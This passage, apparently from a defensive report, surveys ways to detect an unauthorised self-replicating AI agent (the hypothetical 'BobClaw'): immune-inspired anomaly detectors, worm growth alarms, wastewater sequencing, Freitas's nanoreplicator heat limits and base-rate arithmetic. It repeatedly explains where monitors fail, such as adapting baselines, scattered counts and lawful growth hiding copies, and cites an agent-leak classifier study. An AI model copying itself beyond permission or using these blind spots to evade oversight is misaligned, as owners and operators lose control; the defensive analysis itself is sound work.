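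Forrest and her co-authors wanted every computer to generate its own detectors, as each animal makes its own receptors. If four computers each independently miss half of all foreign strings, 6.25% escape all four. D'haeseleer and his co-authors estimated that each computer would need 30,000 to 120,000 detectors to achieve this for a 3.2-megabyte text editor.

Some foreign strings are undetectable however many detectors the computers generate. In the four-piece example above, 1101 is the only possible detector, because each of the other fifteen strings matches some piece of self. It catches eight of the twelve possible foreign strings. The other four are holes, the term D'haeseleer and colleagues use for foreign strings that no detector can match without also matching self. Computers that use the same matching rule have the same holes, so their misses are not independent. One remedy is for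 each computer to rearrange the bits in its own way before comparing them, so that different computers have different holes.

Holes tend to lie close to self. This is convenient when small deviations are harmless, as they often are in a running program's behaviour. It is a weakness against viruses, which are machine code and so resemble the programs they infect more than they resemble random strings. An unauthorised copy of BobClaw is even closer to self, because nearly everything on its server also appears on the servers of lawful agents.

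### A monitor for a university network

In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, Hofmeyr and Forrest extended negative selection from files to network traffic. Their system, LISYS, monitored a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. It encoded each new connection as 49 bits recording the addresses of the two computers and the type of service, such as e-mail. Connections that occurred often counted as normal.

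Each computer in LISYS had its own 100 detectors, and there was no central controller. The system compared each new random detector with live traffic for four days and replaced it if it matched anything. This method didn't require a clean sample of self beforehand, but it relied on attacks being rare during those four days.

A detector that survived training raised an alarm only when its count of matches reached ten. The count fell by about one a day, so an isolated odd connection did not trigger an alarm. The first match also temporarily lowered the threshold for the other detectors on that computer, which helped to catch attacks from several places at once.

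When a LISYS detector raised an alarm, a human operator had one day to confirm it. This confirmation stands in for the second signal that a T cell needs before it attacks. If the operator did nothing, LISYS treated the alarm as false and deleted the detector. If the operator confirmed the alarm, the detectors that matched the intruder most closely became memory detectors. LISYS kept these indefinitely, and they needed only one match to raise an alarm. Ordinary detectors lasted 14 days on average before random ones replaced them, so the gaps in the monitor's coverage kept changing.

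The researchers recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days and used 1.5 million of them to model normal traffic. They also had recordings of seven real incidents, mostly probes for weaknesses but including at least one successful break-in. In 30 simulations, LISYS detected all seven incidents and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. The network had about 25,000 new connections a day, so there was about one false alarm for every 14,000 connections.

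Hofmeyr and Forrest also measured what each mechanism contributed:

| Mechanism | Effect in simulation |
|---|---|
| Requiring ten matches instead of one | Almost ten times fewer false alarms |
| Training detectors for four days instead of half a day | False alarms fell from 15 a day to 1.7 |
| Human confirmation | About three times fewer false alarms |
| Memory detectors | Detection of foreign connections met 20 days earlier rose from 25% to 75% |
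| A different encoding on each computer | Up to three times better detection of foreign connections that resembled normal ones |
| Lowering the threshold after a first match | Up to ten times better detection of an attack from many places |

These are good results for such a small program, but the comparisons are more informative than the headline figures, since seven detections out of seven are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 59%. The researchers also excluded traffic to web and file-transfer servers because these constantly deal with new computers and have no stable pattern of normal connections.

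The test also could not show how many more false alarms a changing network would cause. To simulate months of activity from 50 days of recordings, the researchers drew normal connections at random from a fixed distribution, so nobody in the simulation joined the department, changed jobs or installed new software. The 1.76 false alarms a day came from rare connections within an unchanging pattern of activity.

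LISYS would probably have noticed a worm that tried to connect to many unfamiliar computers in quick succession. But an agent that copies itself to one rented server may make too few unfamiliar connections from its original network to reach a threshold of ten.

### Criticism and replies

In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), Kim and Bentley argued that LISYS recorded too little about each connection, because a connection between two familiar computers can still carry an attack. They described each connection by 33 measurements, including its duration and number of packets, and tested whether negative selection could work with this more detailed definition of self.

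The experiment began with a small sample of e-mail connections, 154 for training and 38 for testing. With *r* set to 4, the formula predicted that 955 candidates would be enough to produce 535 detectors, but the computer had not found a single valid detector after a day. Raising *r* to 9 made detectors easier to find but much more specific. Each one still took about 70 seconds to find, so a set of 1,000 took about 20 hours.

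Those 1,000 detectors caught less than 16% of the records from each of four simulated attacks and 2.28% of random strings. They also flagged 12.63% of the normal connections in the test. Kim and Bentley estimated that catching 80% would take about 644 million detectors and 1,429 years of computing. They seem to have made an arithmetic error, since their printed formula gives about 71 million detectors and 160 years, which is still impractical.

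The experiment shows that negative selection can fail badly on realistic data, but the data may partly explain the failure. The recordings covered only 15 to 20 minutes, and the monitor flagged normal connections almost as often as attacks. Kim and Bentley suspected that the normal and attack records overlapped. If so, another detection method might also have struggled to separate them.

They wanted to keep negative selection but give it a smaller job, closer to what the thymus does, by having it filter out harmful detectors produced by some other process. Their later work modelled that process on clonal selection, in which the most successful detectors multiply and vary. This avoids relying on luck to produce a useful detector.

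Thomas Stibor went further and doubted that negative selection was worth using even when a computer could run it. He began his doctorate hoping to build an intrusion detector with the method, but by the end he had concluded, in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, 2006), that it was unsuitable for the task. He complained that researchers compared versions of negative selection only with each other, never with established statistical methods.

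In real-valued negative selection, detectors are spheres in a space of measurements, and anything that falls inside a sphere is treated as abnormal. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, found that its detection rate was not competitive on a widely used set of network data. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, compared it with a one-class support vector machine, a statistical method that learns a boundary around normal examples and needs no others. They found that negative selection also needed abnormal examples to become accurate. This defeats much of its purpose, which was to find intruders nobody had seen before.

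Filling the space of everything abnormal with spheres becomes hopeless as the number of measurements grows, partly because each measurement adds a dimension and spheres fill less of the space around them in higher dimensions. A circle that just fits inside a square covers 79% of it. The equivalent sphere in ten dimensions covers 0.25% of its cube, and with 33 measurements the share is practically zero. It is usually easier to describe the small region that is normal.

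The time needed to generate detectors proved easier to reduce. D'haeseleer and his co-authors had already described a method whose running time grows linearly with the size of self but exponentially with *r*. In *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, Elberfeld and Textor avoided the exponential growth by building a compressed description of every valid detector instead of listing them. The description can be built in polynomial time, and the monitor checks new strings against it. They developed the approach further in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification* (2011).

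The idea is easiest to see with a simpler kind of detector, which specifies *r* adjacent bits and their position and ignores the rest of the string. The valid detectors are all the combinations of bits and position that never occur in self. A monitor can therefore store the combinations that do occur and raise an alarm at any other. For 200 pieces of 32 bits each, with *r* = 8, it stores at most 5,000 combinations. It raises the same alarms as a complete set of random detectors, without generating detectors.

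This answers the objection about computing time for strings, but not Stibor's objection about accuracy. It also leaves little of the immune analogy, since a monitor that checks whether activity has been recorded before is keeping a list of normal activity. Textor (2012), in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, acknowledged that performance problems had led many researchers to dismiss negative selection as uncompetitive. A designer starting now should probably try an ordinary statistical method first, and use negative selection only if it does better on the same data.

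### Looking for danger instead

Uwe Aickelin, Julie Greensmith and their colleagues at the University of Nottingham used a different idea from immunology, Matzinger's danger model. Applied to a computer, the model implies that an unfamiliar program should cause an alarm only if something also seems to be going wrong.

The dendritic cell algorithm takes its name from the cells that collect fragments of material in the body's tissues and show them to T cells. The monitor records which programs are active, along with signals about the state of the computer. A sudden burst of network errors, for example, suggests danger, while steady traffic suggests safety.

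Many simulated cells sample this information for different lengths of time. Each adds up the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others. When the total reaches a limit, the cell stops sampling and gives every program it has recorded the same label, "dangerous" or "safe", depending on which kind of signal predominated. A program's score is the share of its labels that are "dangerous", so a program labelled dangerous by 80 of the 100 cells that recorded it scores 0.8. A harmless program that happens to be running during an attack will get some bad labels, but it should also appear in many cells that stopped sampling at quieter times.

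In early experiments, the algorithm gave higher scores to a program that was scanning a network than to ordinary programs on the same computer. This result is modest because scanning produces obvious signals and the researchers knew which ones to measure. Despite the biological terms, each cell compares a weighted sum of signals with a limit, as many simple statistical classifiers do. The algorithm's accuracy depends mainly on whether someone has chosen good signals.

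Hofmeyr and Forrest had similarly hoped to replace the human who confirmed LISYS's alarms with automatic evidence of damage, such as a drop in a computer's performance. Combining the two approaches would let a monitor ignore new software that causes no trouble. But it is very difficult to choose signals that would reveal a quiet replicator. A hosting company could count abuse complaints, unpaid bills and sudden surges in use as signs of danger, but the forgotten copy of BobClaw produces none of these until Alice's card expires.

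### Testing defences on harmless behaviour

Shen and colleagues use negative selection in a new way in their Agent-Native Immune System, the design mentioned earlier for protecting AI agents from hijacking. When an agent detects a possible attack on itself, the system analyses what went wrong and proposes several small changes to the agent's defences, which the designers call vaccines. A vaccine might be a rule that blocks a certain use of a tool, or an adjustment to the model's internal calculations.

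A component called the Thymus Simulator then tests each candidate vaccine on a library of harmless agent behaviour. The vaccine's autoimmunity rate is the share of this behaviour that it blocks.

The system rejects any vaccine whose rate exceeds a limit, which the designers say is typically between 0.01 and 0.05. It also rejects a vaccine if the agent's reasoning becomes noticeably less consistent with its goal. The system puts the remaining vaccines into use, and the library grows as the agent gains experience.

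This is close to the filtering role that Kim and Bentley recommended. The candidates are responses to an actual problem, so the system does not have to generate millions of them at random. It also tolerates a few mistakes, whereas the 1994 algorithm discarded a detector after a single match with self.

All of this is still a proposal, and Shen and his co-authors report no measured autoimmunity rates, response times or success against attacks. They say that experiments are still to come. Their limit of 1% to 5% is a design choice, and they acknowledge that nobody has a good method for setting it. It may also be too high, since an agent that takes 2,000 harmless actions a day would have 20 blocked at 1% and 100 at 5%. If 20 vaccines each blocked a different 1% of harmless behaviour, together they would block 20%, so the designers also require some combinations of vaccines to stay under the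 limit.

The library of harmless examples also needs to be large. A vaccine that blocks none of 100 examples could still block nearly 3% of harmless activity in use. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 examples with none blocked, and those examples must resemble what the agent will do in future.

A designer could test rules for detecting unauthorised replication in the same way. The library would contain backups, software updates, moves to new laptops and copies that owners had requested. The designer would discard any rule that flagged too many of these before putting it into use. But the remaining rules would still need the records of permission discussed earlier to tell a requested copy from an unauthorised one.

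### When normal activity keeps changing

Every method in this section except the danger-based one depends on a reliable record of normal activity. In *An Artificial Immune System Architecture for Computer Security Applications*, Harmer, Williams and colleagues (2002) point out that negative selection is guaranteed to avoid false alarms only if self is static. D'haeseleer and his co-authors likewise list an accurate and stable description of self as a requirement. In their review *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, Kim, Bentley, Aickelin, Greensmith and colleagues (2008) blame changes in normal use for many of anomaly detectors' false alarms.

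A finished program usually meets this requirement because its files stay the same until the next update, but an AI agent does not. BobClaw may book flights on Monday, write software on Tuesday and compare insurance policies on Wednesday, contacting websites it has never used before each time. Its behaviour may also change when the model provider releases a new version, without Alice doing anything. This makes BobClaw similar to the web servers that Hofmeyr and Forrest had to leave out of their test.

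If the monitor's record stays fixed, false alarms accumulate. Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 agents and each does something new once a month. The company would get about 330 alarms a day even if it had no replicators.

A monitor that keeps updating its record of normal activity may come to treat a replicator as normal. LISYS adapted by replacing old detectors with new ones trained on recent traffic. This works as long as normal activity changes slowly, but the new detectors also learn to ignore any intruder that is active throughout their training. With an average detector lifetime of 14 days, only about 12% of the ordinary detectors in place when a copy arrived would remain after a month. If those detectors missed the copy at first, their replacements would be even less likely to catch it, because LISYS would have discarded any candidate that matched the copy's regular traffic. The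 longer a replicator runs, the more chances a monitor should have to detect it, but this kind of adaptation removes many of them.

Shorter memories and longer training periods only move the balance between these two errors. A more promising approach is to measure something that changes less than the agent's daily work. Hofmeyr and Forrest considered the choice of what to encode the most important step in applying their design, and the same is probably true here. Alice's agent does different things every day, but normally only one instance of it is running. If the model provider compares requests in the way described earlier and finds that two servers are sending BobClaw's memory, that is a departure from normal regardless of what the requests are about.

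A move to a new server would briefly look like an unauthorised copy. But the old instance stops after a move, whereas an unauthorised copy usually leaves both running, so the provider could wait a day before raising an alarm. This would suit owners like Alice, who have one agent and rarely move it. It would work much less well for a company that runs hundreds of agents on Kubernetes, where the number of instances rises and falls all day.

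## Recognising the growth of a hidden population

The methods described so far mostly examine one program, connection or server at a time. A monitor can instead count traces such as new servers or failed connections across many places and check whether the count is growing exponentially, meaning that it doubles at regular intervals. A replicator that multiplies freely produces this pattern because each copy can make more copies. Like an anomaly detector, the monitor needs no captured sample, only traces that increase with the number of copies.

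An alarm that detects growth will miss a single forgotten copy of BobClaw, because that copy isn't multiplying. It will also miss a population that keeps dying back, as the Spore.fun agents did.

### How large the population gets before an alarm

Suppose that one unauthorised copy of BobClaw starts making others, and each of those does the same. The monitor has 1% of the copies in view and raises an alarm after five sightings. On average, it will have five copies in view when about 500 exist. Starting from one copy, that takes about nine doublings, since 2<sup>9</sup> is 512. In general,

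doublings before detection ≈ log<sub>2</sub>(sightings needed ÷ coverage)

If the population doubles every three hours, nine doublings take 27 hours. If it doubles every 30 days, they take nine months.

The figure of 500 is only an average. If copies land at random, there is a 44% chance that the monitor will detect fewer than five when there are 500 copies, but only a 3% chance when there are 1,000, so one more doubling makes detection nearly certain.

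With ten times the coverage, the alarm comes at 50 copies instead of 500. That is only 3.3 doublings earlier, which saves about 10 hours in the fast case and 100 days in the slow one.

So far the example assumes that nothing else looks like a copy. Suppose the monitor also counts 100 harmless look-alikes on a typical day, such as newly rented servers that contact a model provider. If they appear independently, the daily count will typically vary by about 10 (the square root of 100), and an excess of 30 will occur by chance roughly once a year. The copies have to add about 30 sightings a day to stand out, which takes 3,000 copies at 1% coverage. Increasing coverage tenfold then helps even less, because the monitor also counts ten times as many look-alikes.

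| Coverage | Look-alikes seen each day | Copies at detection | Doublings | Time if doubling every 3 hours | Time if doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 500 | 9.0 | 27 hours | 9 months |
| 10% | 0 | 50 | 5.6 | 17 hours | 5.6 months |
| 1% | 100 | 3,000 | 11.6 | 35 hours | 11.5 months |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 9.9 | 30 hours | 10 months |

A designer may therefore gain more by choosing a trace that few lawful systems leave than by adding sensors. A monitor with 1% coverage that could exclude nearly all look-alikes would again need only 500 copies to recognise growth, which would save more time than the extra sensors in the last row.

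### Early warning of computer worms

A large count on one day may be a burst of unrelated activity, so Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed looking for a steady rate of growth, which they summed up as "detecting the trend, not the rate". Their sensors record attempts to contact unused internet addresses, as a network telescope does.

Early in an outbreak, nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, so each infected machine infects others at a roughly constant rate, α. The number of infected machines, *I*, then grows from one minute to the next according to

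I<sub>t</sub> ≈ (1 + α) × I<sub>t−1</sub>

For Code Red, a worm of 2001, α was about 0.03 per minute, so the number doubled roughly every 23 minutes. The monitor tries to find out whether any such constant rate exists:

1. It counts suspicious connection attempts every minute.
2. If the count stays above twice its normal average for three minutes in a row, the monitor starts a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements.
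3. Each minute, the filter predicts the next count from its current estimate of α, compares the prediction with the actual count, and corrects the estimate.
4. If the estimate settles around a positive value, the monitor reports a worm. If the estimate hovers around zero or never settles, the monitor treats the burst as noise.

Zou and his co-authors tested this on a simulation of Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines, ten of them infected at the start. The sensors covered only about a million addresses, or one in every 4,096. Each infected machine tried 358 addresses a minute, so it hit a sensor about once every 11 minutes. The sensors normally recorded about 30 hits a minute. By these figures, roughly 340 infected machines would add another 30 hits a minute, enough to start the filter.

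In one run, the filter started after 128 minutes. Its estimate had settled by the time the worm had infected between 1% and 2% of the vulnerable machines, between 199 and 223 minutes. The estimate of α also let the researchers calculate how many machines were vulnerable long before the worm had reached most of them.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2005) improved the method in *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* by using the logarithm of the count. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and random variation matters less as the count rises. This version detected Code Red after 157 minutes, when the worm had infected 0.3% of the vulnerable machines, or about 1,080. Code Red took about four more hours to reach 80%. That is a useful warning, but the approach gave far less time against the much faster Slammer worm, which infected 1% of its targets in 45 seconds in the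 2003 simulation.

The later paper also tested where to put the sensors, using a worm that tries addresses in sequence instead of at random. With a million addresses in 16 large blocks, the sensors recorded less than 0.1% of the infected machines during the outbreak. With the same number of addresses in 1,024 small blocks, they recorded up to 4%, and the monitor detected the worm before it had infected 1.3% of its targets.

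These percentages come from simulations whose background noise was scaled up from measurements on a single network. The operator of a real monitor would also have to choose how often to count before knowing how fast the worm was spreading. If BobClaw's copies double every three hours, they multiply 256-fold between one daily count and the next. If a worm takes months to spread, counts taken every minute would each contain too few sightings to show the trend. Zou and colleagues suggest running several filters at once, each with a different interval. A later proposal, *Towards Early Warning Against Internet Worms Based on Critical-Sized Networks*, addresses how much of the internet to watch, since monitoring a larger network gives fewer false alarms but takes more work.

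The method assumes that only worms make the count grow exponentially. This is reasonable when counting attempts to contact unused addresses, because lawful programs seldom make them. It is less reasonable when counting servers that contact a model provider, because popular software also spreads exponentially for a while.

### Growing sequences in wastewater

Infected people shed viral genetic material into sewers, where biologists can measure it. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed sampling waterways and wastewater around the world, recording how common each genetic sequence normally is, and searching for sequences that become steadily more common. The technique, metagenomic sequencing, reads whatever genetic material a sample contains instead of testing for particular organisms, so in principle it could reveal a virus or an invasive species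 that nobody had yet described.

The project that followed is now part of SecureBio, an organisation that works on defences against pandemics. The project's co-leader, Jeff Kaufman, has estimated that a system costing about $10 million a year could detect a new pathogen before it had infected one person in 1,000, though he regards this as uncertain. In a city of a million, that is 1,000 people, or about ten doublings from the first case. If infections double every three days, this takes a month. Nine more doublings, or 27 days, would bring the total to half the city, although real epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect.

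The work needs a great deal of sequencing. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, as the project was then known, received $3.03 million to expand to three sequencing runs a week, each reading roughly 25 billion fragments. If one fragment in a billion came from a particular virus, the three runs would find about 75 of its fragments a week. A doubling to 150 the following week would stand out if nothing else affected the count.

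In *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*, Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023) simulated how much of the COVID-19 virus infected people shed. They found that the concentration in wastewater varied even when the number of infected people stayed the same, so a rise between two samples may not mean that an outbreak is growing. Detection can also depend less on whose waste a laboratory samples than on how much other microbes obscure the virus, as McLaren (2026) notes in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a statistical model for estimating how sensitive wastewater sequencing is.

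The original idea of detecting growth in any sequence is also the least developed part. When Kaufman gave his estimate, the component closest to use searched for places where a known virus's sequence joins one that does not belong there, a possible sign of genetic engineering, which is closer to looking for a signature than to detecting growth. Tracking the growth of known sequences needed more development, and recognising entirely new ones was still a research problem. Even a perfect growth detector would need these other methods, because ordinary influenza also grows exponentially at the start of every winter.

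### Waste heat from self-replicating machines

Robert Freitas applied the same reasoning to the microscopic self-replicating machines that Drexler had imagined. Nobody has built one, and nobody knows whether one could work. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Freitas asked how quickly such machines could consume all living matter, a process he called "ecophagy", and whether anyone would notice in time.

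His starting point was simple exponential growth:

M(t) = M<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>t/τ</sup>

Here M<sub>0</sub> is the mass of the first machine, M(t) is the total mass after time *t*, and τ is the replication time. Freitas assumed a first machine of 70 million atoms, weighing 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms. The carbon in all living things could supply about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of machines. Solving the equation for *t* gives about 76 replication times. With a replication time of 100 seconds, which he considered a plausible minimum, the machines would reach that mass in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes per generation.

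This is only a mathematical limit. Machines released in one place and carried by the wind would need about a month to spread around the world, and some of the elements they needed might be scarce. Freitas considered waste heat the more restrictive limit. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 megajoules. A population that grew too quickly would therefore heat its surroundings until they boiled or burned.

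To find the fastest possible growth at a given temperature, Freitas compared the heat from the last doubling with the heat that the Earth can lose to space:

t<sub>last</sub> ≈ E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − P<sub>sun</sub>)

*E* is the heat the machines release in that doubling. The first term in the brackets is the heat that a planet of radius *R* radiates at temperature *T*, where ε and σ are constants that describe how well a warm surface radiates. P<sub>sun</sub> is the heat from sunlight. The difference is the extra heat the machines can release without making the planet hotter than *T*.

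With 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of living matter and 100 megajoules per kilogram, *E* is 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. In this simple model, sunlight alone keeps the Earth at about 8°C. If the average rises by 4°C, the planet can lose an extra 10<sup>16</sup> watts. Dividing one by the other gives 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, which Freitas rounds to 20 months. Faster growth means more heat:

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
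|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (a rise of 4°C) | 19 months | 58 days | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 46 days | 5 days | 67 minutes |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that a replicator slow enough to add only 4°C would take about 20 months to finish, long enough for people to respond. That figure seems to cover only the last doubling. Elsewhere in the paper, he uses a rule that all the doublings slowed by heat together take about twice as long as the last one, which would make the total more than three years. But 4°C is also a very late alarm, because the corresponding 10<sup>16</sup> watts is, by Freitas's figures, about a thousand times the power humanity was generating in 2000.

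Freitas therefore recommended more sensitive monitoring. Satellites would scan the Earth's whole surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and other instruments would look for changes in greenhouse gases. If the technology advanced far enough, monitors would also sample land, sea and air directly for the machines. He recognised that sampling would also pick up many false targets, such as bacteria and dust. He also called for an immediate moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, and for a long-term research programme on detection and defence.

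Freitas also considered replicators that would not start by consuming living things. He calculated that a population spread evenly over the sea floor would warm the water noticeably once it reached about 20 million kilograms. By then, it would have used less than a billionth of the carbon available in the ocean.

Airborne machines would give much less warning. In Freitas's fastest case, solar-powered machines would dim sunlight by 1% after 1.85 days and block it entirely after 2 days, so an alarm at 1% would come only three and a half hours before darkness. Dust monitors like those used in computer chip factories might detect the machines at a millionth of that concentration, if engineers could make the monitors better at distinguishing machines from dust. By his growth formula, this would extend the warning to only about 14 hours.

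### Objections to Freitas

Freitas's paper drew quick replies on internet mailing lists. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the calculations but not the conclusion. He found the 20-month case absurd because it assumed that a replicator could consume the whole biosphere while trying not to attract attention. He argued that people would notice the destruction long before the temperature had risen by 4°C.

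The result also depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas himself quotes 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon for plants, and Drexler thought 0.1 might be possible in theory. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules, a case Freitas had estimated would take seven months would take about three weeks. A designer who wanted to avoid detection would have a strong reason to reduce waste heat.

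Finney then argued that growth could start in so many places at once that no single spot would look unusual. By the time the average temperature had risen by 4°C, the population might be only six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes by Freitas's figures, from heating the planet to boiling point. Robert Bradbury (2000), replying on the same list, doubted that growth could be so even, because deserts and polar regions contain little living matter. The machines would multiply faster elsewhere and create hot spots. He proposed supplementing the satellites with a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to detect chemical changes in air and water. Finney answered that there might still be billions of hot spots, and that better sensors would bring the alarm forward by only minutes or an hour.

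Bradbury's sensors would be valuable against an accident in one place, which is mainly what he intended the satellites for. Finney's argument is stronger for widespread growth at the speeds in Freitas's paper, because each doubling takes little more than a minute. Those speeds are speculative, however, and a replicator that took a day to double would leave much more time.

Peter McCluskey (2000), writing on another list, argued that heat was the wrong thing to measure. A replicator might destroy far more than it converted into copies of itself, so the damage could spread about ten times faster than the heat limit suggests. Like Finney, he objected to the implication that detection was the hardest part, because AIDS, wildfires and military invasions all cause great harm even when people know about them early.

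Finney also noticed a mismatch between the defences and the threat. In one example, Freitas imagined 10<sup>21</sup> microscopic monitors that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. This system could hardly be ready before the replicators it was meant to catch, because it would need far more advanced technology than they did. In the main calculation, the replicators were less efficient than plants.

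By 2004 the threat seemed less pressing. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) still thought defences were feasible, though only with considerable effort. They quote Drexler's later view that factories could make things atom by atom without free-living replicators, so there was little incentive to build them. They also quote the computer scientist Bill Joy, who considered a worldwide shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anybody deploying it.

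The Lifeboat Foundation, which studies threats to human survival, proposed such a shield anyway in 2006, under the name NanoShield. Its *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) ruled out paying for orbiting lasers or clouds of defensive machines in the near future and made a small theoretical study the immediate goal. Freitas planned that study in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, asking for $30,000 to examine whether the chemistry for assembling diamond would work at room temperature. His earlier calculations suggested that machines could assemble diamond reliably at about −193°C, but might make too many errors in ordinary surroundings to produce working copies. If so, diamond-based replicators could not multiply in the open, and a monitor would have much less to detect.

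### When growth is too fast or too slow

Fast growth of any replicator is easy to see but leaves little time to act. If BobClaw's copies double every three hours, the alarm comes after 27 hours, at 500 copies. If the staff then spend a day checking whether the alarm is genuine, the population reaches 128,000, provided it doesn't run out of money or servers. With a 30-day doubling time, it would grow by only 12 copies during that day.

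Before the alarm, the slow population is harder to detect because its growth of about 2.3% a day is easy to confuse with an ordinary change in business. Detection is harder still if the monitor updates its record of normal activity. Suppose it compares each day's count with the count 30 days earlier. The copies now add 30 sightings a day, but they were adding 15 a month ago, so the monitor measures an excess of only 15. The population has to reach 6,000 before the measured excess reaches 30, which takes another month.

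Scattering the counts across companies has a similar effect. Suppose that ten companies each run a tenth of the sensors and do not share their counts. Each sees ten look-alikes a day instead of 100, and needs an excess of about 9.5 to notice anything. If the copies are spread evenly, the companies reach that point only at about 9,500 copies, compared with 3,000 if they had pooled their counts. This delays detection by 1.7 doublings, or 50 days in the slow case.

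Lawful growth may hide the replicator altogether. Suppose a group of hosting companies has 100,000 lawful agents, and the number grows by 26% a month, doubling every three months. Adding 500 unauthorised copies that double every month raises the overall monthly growth rate from 26.0% to 26.4%. No filter could reliably attribute that difference to a replicator, because a new advertising campaign might have the same effect.

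A model provider could narrow the search by counting only agents whose memory appears on two or more servers. This would exclude the agents of most owners like Alice, making 500 copies of BobClaw much easier to see. But companies that run hundreds of instances of the same agent would add to the count whenever their business grew.

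## Setting the alarm threshold when replicators are rare

A replicator is easiest to remove while only a few copies exist, but at that stage almost everything a monitor examines is harmless, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. People tend to overlook this, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), starting from a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does.

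### Working out precision

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Let R mean that a host carries a replicator, H that it is harmless, and A that the monitor raises an alarm. The probability that a host carries a replicator, given an alarm, is the probability of both together divided by the probability of an alarm:

P(R | A) = P(R and A) ÷ P(A)

The top of this fraction is the base rate multiplied by the detection rate, P(R) × P(A | R). The bottom includes the same quantity plus the false alarms, which are the share of harmless hosts multiplied by the false-alarm rate, P(H) × P(A | H). Putting these in gives Bayes' theorem:

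P(R | A) = P(R) P(A | R) ÷ [P(R) P(A | R) + P(H) P(A | H)]

In the earlier example of 1,000 rented servers, the monitor raised 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so its precision was 8 in 107, or 7.5%.

Suppose a monitor checks 100 million hosts a day, of which 10 carry a replicator. Its detection rate is 99% and its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Each day it raises about 10 true alarms and 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 10,000 is correct. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, a day's alarms take about 16,700 hours, or a day's work for roughly 2,100 full-time analysts.

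A better detection rate would hardly help, since the monitor already finds nearly all ten replicators. For half the alarms to be correct, false alarms would have to fall to about ten a day, which requires a false-alarm rate of about one in ten million.

The same theorem is often easier to use with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 990 here, which is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds before the alarm were one to ten million, so afterwards they are still only about one to 10,000.

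Axelsson's example was a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. When Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests, a few detectors came close, but several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people in the field still had no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate must be.

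The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per host. A monitor that checks a host every hour has 24 chances a day to flag it wrongly. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, ran conversations in which one AI agent pressed another to reveal a secret that its operator had told it to keep. Before each output, a small classifier used the second agent's internal activity to predict whether it was about to reveal the secret. The classifier caught 31 of 38 leaks while flagging about 5% of the harmless steps, and 24% of its flags were correct. But conversations without a leak typically had 23 steps, and 59% of them received at least one flag, so an operator who stopped an agent at the first flag would have stopped most of the agents that leaked nothing.

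If the flags had been independent, the figure would have been about 69%. It was lower because false alarms clustered in the same conversations. Such clustering can save work on a monitored network, because an analyst can exempt a backup server that keeps setting off the alarm. However, the monitor will then miss a real replicator on that server.

### A second test

The most powerful remedy is a second test that makes different mistakes. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 and it examines only the hosts that the first test flagged. If the tests are independent, their false-alarm rates multiply:

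1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The second test reduces the 100,000 false alarms to ten. If it also has a detection rate of 99%, both tests flag about 9.8 of the ten replicators, and about half the remaining alarms are correct. This requires a second examination of 100,000 hosts a day and slightly raises the chance of missing a replicator.

Independence is a demanding condition here. It requires that a harmless host that triggers the first test be no more likely than any other harmless host to trigger the second. Suppose that 1% of the first test's false alarms come from people moving their agents to new servers, and that these moves trigger the second test too. About 1,000 false alarms then remain, and precision is 1% instead of 50%. In the worst case, every harmless host that triggers the second test also triggers the first, which leaves 10,000 false alarms and a precision of one in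 1,000.
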